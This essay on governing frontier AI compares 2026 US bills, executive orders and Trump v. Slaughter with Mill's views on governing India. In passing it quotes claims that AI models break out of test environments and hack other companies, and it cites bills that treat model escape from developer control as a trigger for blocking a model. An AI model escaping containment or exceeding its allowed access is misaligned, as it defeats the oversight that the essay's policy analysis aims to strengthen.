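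Most serious proposals belong in the first row. At the lightest end, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies largely on private bodies and describes frontier AI as practical to regulate because so few firms build it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the American government their models before release. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. At the heavy end, the Ban Superintelligence Act would require companies to get permits from a new federal department for advanced work, but they would stay private (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

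In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes any government control or ownership of AI. He observes that every major technological revolution has produced calls for central control. That is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that the current call to control AI is mistaken.

Proposals for shared ownership vary in how much control they would share. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Tech Policy Press, *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?*), mainly so that citizens share in the profits. In June 2026 President Trump spoke of making the companies "a partnership" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), and when asked in the autumn about taking stakes he said "I might" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US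 might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have a say as well as a share of the money, including "the ability to stand up and say no" (CPA Practice Advisor, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). His bill would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies and let a commission vote the shares.

Public shareholding has the same drawback as India's opium revenue. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000. Voters would then lose money whenever the commission blocked a profitable product. Some of the profit would also come from customers abroad, who would get neither the payment nor a vote.

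Very few people propose a government takeover of AI companies. Schneier and Sanders do, but only if the markets reject the companies first. They would turn the companies' research operations into national laboratories under Congress and run the computers like a public utility. The Cairo Review also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but interprets it as contingency planning. The bridge powers' multinational project would also put governments in charge of building AI, but as a new effort that leaves existing companies alone.

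A government can move along this scale without announcing it. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will first demand information from the companies, then a say over releases, then close involvement in their work, and will consider seizure only after a crisis. It calls this "soft nationalization" and argues that the first steps have already happened. The Company lost power in a similar way. Talking Points Memo describes it as "regulated and nationalized in stages", and the directors had lost control of war and diplomacy well before 1858, so ownership is an unreliable guide to who decides.

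### Which of Mill's forecasts apply?

Mill wanted government supervision in India, so he cannot fairly be quoted against public supervision of AI. In 1861 he wrote that a permanent expert body should govern India, with the changing ministry keeping "only a right of inspection, and a negative voice". The Board of Control had more power than that, because it could rewrite a despatch as well as refuse it. An equivalent power over AI would let an official alter the design of every new model before release. That goes further than the June order, and probably further than most members of Congress would want.

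Mill's forecasts about ministers and appointments depend on the government running the business. A minister who holds office briefly and knows little about AI can do some damage by refusing a licence, but much more by deciding what a national laboratory builds, whom it hires and which countries may use the results. Each election could change all these decisions. Mill's warning about an advisory council that shields the minister also matters most when the minister makes the decisions.

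Mill's forecasts about inattention and lobbying apply more broadly, because legislators and well-connected interests can pressure a regulator too. With AI, the best-connected interest would often be the companies themselves. They would be more like the merchants and settlers whose influence Mill wanted to limit than the East India Company directors he wanted to keep in charge.

The June order to Anthropic also shows that a government can make the kind of decision Mill feared without owning the company it affects. Anthropic still owned its models, but for a time it could not offer them to anyone. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies and a cloud-computing company apparently improvising the process, without giving Anthropic evidence or specifics.

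## What does India's record suggest for the design of public AI oversight?

A public body that oversees AI needs experts whom politicians cannot quietly bypass. The Council of India made ministers back down in the 1870s because its members saw plans early, could not easily lose their seats and could write objections that the Opposition might use. It lost influence once ministers found ways round it. Parliament had by then given up the inquiries that once made it examine India on a fixed date, and the people of India had no vote in British elections. These findings suggest five questions to ask about any public body for AI:

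1. Can the politician in charge remove the experts or ignore them?
2. Must that politician record reasons for overruling them?
3. Which secret or urgent routes avoid them?
4. Does a full public review recur on a fixed date?
5. Who speaks for affected people who cannot vote?

### The proposals before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, goes furthest. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing institute, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

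Anthropic had been circulating a milder draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

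Until Congress acts, the main federal rules come from the executive order of June 2026.

| | Who tests the models | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a model, limit the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse permission to release a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but not set binding safety standards |
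| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Block a model that poses an imminent risk above the thresholds |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Security agencies, using a classified benchmark | Formally, only ask for early access |

### Who can dismiss the experts?

The Great American AI Act, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, would have put CAISI under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Mill would have expected such a director to avoid annoying the Secretary. But Lord Salisbury's own appointees to the Council of India resisted him, probably because their seats were secure and most could not expect a second term.

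The US Supreme Court has now made it much harder for Congress to give a regulator that kind of protection. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, whom the law allowed a president to dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, anyway. On 29 June 2026 the Court sided with him by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent, and presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

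Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned much as Palmerston had in 1858. He wrote that officials must remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Mill replied that voters at home would not feel the effects of bad government abroad, and his reply still applies to people outside the United States.

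The ruling still leaves room for some independent bodies. Roberts gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as an example of a body that does not necessarily hold executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). On the same day, the Court found that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). Mill had also used a central bank, the Bank of England, as an example of a lasting expert body. But a court would probably see an AI regulator that could refuse licences or block models as more like the Federal Trade Commission.

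Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is an existing example. Its head serves for fifteen years, and only Congress can remove him or her. A similar AI office could investigate and publish. It could not block an AI model, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. This would be weaker than Mill wanted, but the Council of India also got much of its influence from what members of Parliament might read.

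Britain has more freedom to protect its experts, but has not used it for AI. The government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 inside a department, without an Act of Parliament. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and neither government needed its legislature's permission. Parliament could give the British institute stronger legal protection. For example, the Chancellor of the Exchequer needs the consent of a Commons committee to dismiss the economists who run the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's forecasts.

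### Reasons on the record

A written record of disagreement matters more now that a president can dismiss regulators so easily. Under the Act of 1858, a minister who overruled a majority of the Council had to record his reasons. American agencies already have to give reasons for most decisions that a court can review, so if the government blocks a model, the company can sue and make officials explain the decision. A decision to do nothing is much harder to challenge, and outsiders may never learn that the government's own testers objected.

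An official who acts on a warning therefore has to explain more than one who ignores it. The MONITOR Act would partly correct this by requiring the government to approve each advanced model, so that letting a model proceed would also be a decision. Under the other bills, Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to publish the testers' main findings, and the reasons for rejecting them, whenever a model goes ahead against their advice.

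An American law of 1957 offers a precedent by requiring a committee of outside specialists to review applications for nuclear reactors and publish its reports. In 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum, but he could not end the reviews required by law. The Council of India soon lost its first look at despatches because the practice rested only on habit, so an AI adviser's right to see a decision early and comment on it needs to be in the statute.

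Anthropic's draft bill is stronger in requiring reasons than in granting powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) says that the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. A judge would then weigh the evidence, but the standard is high. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

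The draft would also require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. This would guarantee that an official heard the worst news, but on its own it would not reveal a less certain disagreement, such as a belief that a company had probably crossed one of its own warning thresholds.

### Classified benchmarks and emergency orders

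The June 2026 executive order relies heavily on secrecy. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary helps design the process, but the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. By mid-October the administration had not released the resulting framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it applied to. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, objected in a statement on Capitol Releases that the order also did not specify what officials should do after finding a threat.

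Companies formally take part by choice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only, because the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. CNBC reported in July that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

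Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published a test of hacking ability, attackers would learn what to try and developers could train their models to pass. India's record suggests that experts should still see what the public does not. During the Mesopotamian campaign, lawful secrecy left even the Council of India uninformed. Congress could let the executive classify results but require it to show them to CAISI's staff and to a committee of members with security clearance. Singh found that ministers after 1874 usually showed secret business to the Council's political committee, which suggests that such an arrangement is workable.

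Urgent decisions create a different problem. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary might be able to stop a model without most of the new system for judging which models to stop. The sponsors want the power ready in case of a serious and immediate danger, which is reasonable given how fast AI is advancing.

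An AI law could copy the Act of 1858 by requiring the Secretary to record why an urgent order could not wait. It could also make emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless the testers examined the evidence and the Secretary published reasons for renewal. These rules would still have allowed the government's order to Anthropic in June, but officials would soon have had to defend it.

### Dates that force a review

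AI changes too quickly to be reviewed only every twenty years, as the East India Company was in its charter inquiries. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House has also set dates, but they are weaker. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies said only that they would "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

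All these dates concern the companies. The old charter inquiries examined the whole system, including the minister's part in it, but Congress would not learn from an annual audit of Anthropic whether CAISI was good at testing.

The time limits in the June draft of the Great American AI Act were a more useful device, perhaps by accident. According to Axios, the draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Congress would then have had to decide whether CAISI deserved more funding and whether to keep overriding state laws.

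Expiry dates are risky because legislators can miss them. An American law of 2015 that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft Great American AI Act would also have renewed that law. Companies benefit from delay when safety rules lapse, so Congress could reduce the risk by putting the expiry date on the companies' exemption from state laws instead. Companies would then have a strong reason to press Congress to revisit the subject, much as the East India Company once had to seek a new charter.

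### A voice for people without a vote

The three December bills help Americans who think Washington has neglected them, because none would override stronger state laws. More than a dozen advocacy groups had asked the Senate for this in September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Someone in Illinois who wants stricter audits can therefore still get them from a legislature they help elect.

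Nobody abroad has an equivalent. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* examines what the American order means for other countries' control over their own AI. It finds that within weeks the US government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the decision about who may use these models as quietly moving out of open politics.

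The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If American courts accepted claims from abroad, some foreigners would have a remedy, but only against the developer and only after the harm. The Act would not help a hospital that lost access to a model because of a government order.

Testing institutes in other countries could represent some of these people. Britain's institute has tested leading American models, which gives British ministers their own source of information. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation, and Conner leaves open whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Congress could settle the question by protecting such sharing with allies.

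India also shows the risk of token seats, since John Morley himself chose the first Indian members of the Council of India. An international advisory panel on American AI rules would represent foreigners only if they, or at least their governments, chose its members. A right to notice and a hearing before the US government cuts off foreign users would be more modest and probably more useful, as long as real emergencies were exempt.

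### Policy reversals since January 2025

Mill feared that party advantage would decide Indian questions. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That looks like what Mill predicted. In India, party conflict produced a change that abrupt only in 1880.

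The next reversal also came under Trump. Until spring 2026, his administration opposed measures that might slow AI down, including in a July 2025 action plan and a December 2025 executive order. In May 2026 it drafted an order that reportedly asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, and in early June he signed a version with a 30-day limit. Arnold & Porter describes this sequence in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), and Cameron calls the change drastic in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The Center for American Progress traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking.

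An administration should change its mind in response to new evidence, and steady policy has its own dangers, as the British parties' long agreement on cotton and civil service examinations showed. But the administration changed course without settled rules. In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that AI executives who had supported deregulation were soon complaining that the improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. The executives have an obvious interest, but unpredictable rules are hard on cautious companies as well as reckless ones.

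Party control could still become a bigger problem. British prime ministers usually let a Viceroy appointed by their opponents finish his term, although no law required it. After Trump v. Slaughter, a new president can replace almost every regulator on their first day in office. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor is a small but encouraging sign, because a statute with support from both parties would be harder to reverse than an executive order.

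### What METR could see and publish

Work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a recent test of Mill's fear of official ignorance. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

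METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main index of capabilities, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its competitors' were. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

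Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, and publishing it might have made the race between companies worse. But a member of Congress who reads the report learns the conclusion without seeing most of the best evidence for it.

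METR's experience partly supports Mill. Anthropic knew things that the public did not, and METR learned them only because Anthropic let it in. METR's evaluators could also talk to staff directly, which suggests a remedy that London lacked during the Orissa famine, when warnings from junior officials got no further than Calcutta. Government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could do the same without needing an invitation.

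Even with access, however, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, because it had several plausible explanations. Mill assumed that experts knew the answers and ministers did not, but in AI the experts may not know either. A regulator should therefore have to publish how confident its testers are, as METR did.

METR had also kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. This worked rather like the Council of India's book of dissents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met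 its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's criticism may not have affected the timing, but investors and legislators could compare the two accounts, which they could not have done if METR had advised the company in private.

### The companies' own interests

Many critics of the AI industry would say that focusing on ministers misses the main danger. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She pointed out that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asks that the government, "not AI companies",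 set the standards. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft bill shows the company putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

India's record gives this argument a good deal of support. Officials there took nine years to write the rules for admitting Indians to posts like their own, and even Mill, an unusually conscientious man, defended the Company's opium revenue. They didn't need to be corrupt for their judgement to follow their employer's interests. AI companies have much more money at stake, so letting them write the standards for their own models would be rash.

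But English commercial interests did their worst damage in India through the government, as Lancashire's manufacturers did over the cotton duties. AI companies can also work through officials. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan proposing that Congress copy several state laws, strengthen CAISI, and then stop the states from legislating. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the plan. OpenAI may sincerely prefer one competent regulator to fifty uneven ones, but one regulator is also easier to lobby.

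Payment for tests is a good place to guard against this. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But a company that also chose its evaluator could still switch to a more lenient one the following year, and evaluators would know that. The regulator could instead collect a fee from the companies and assign each of them an evaluator for a single fixed term.
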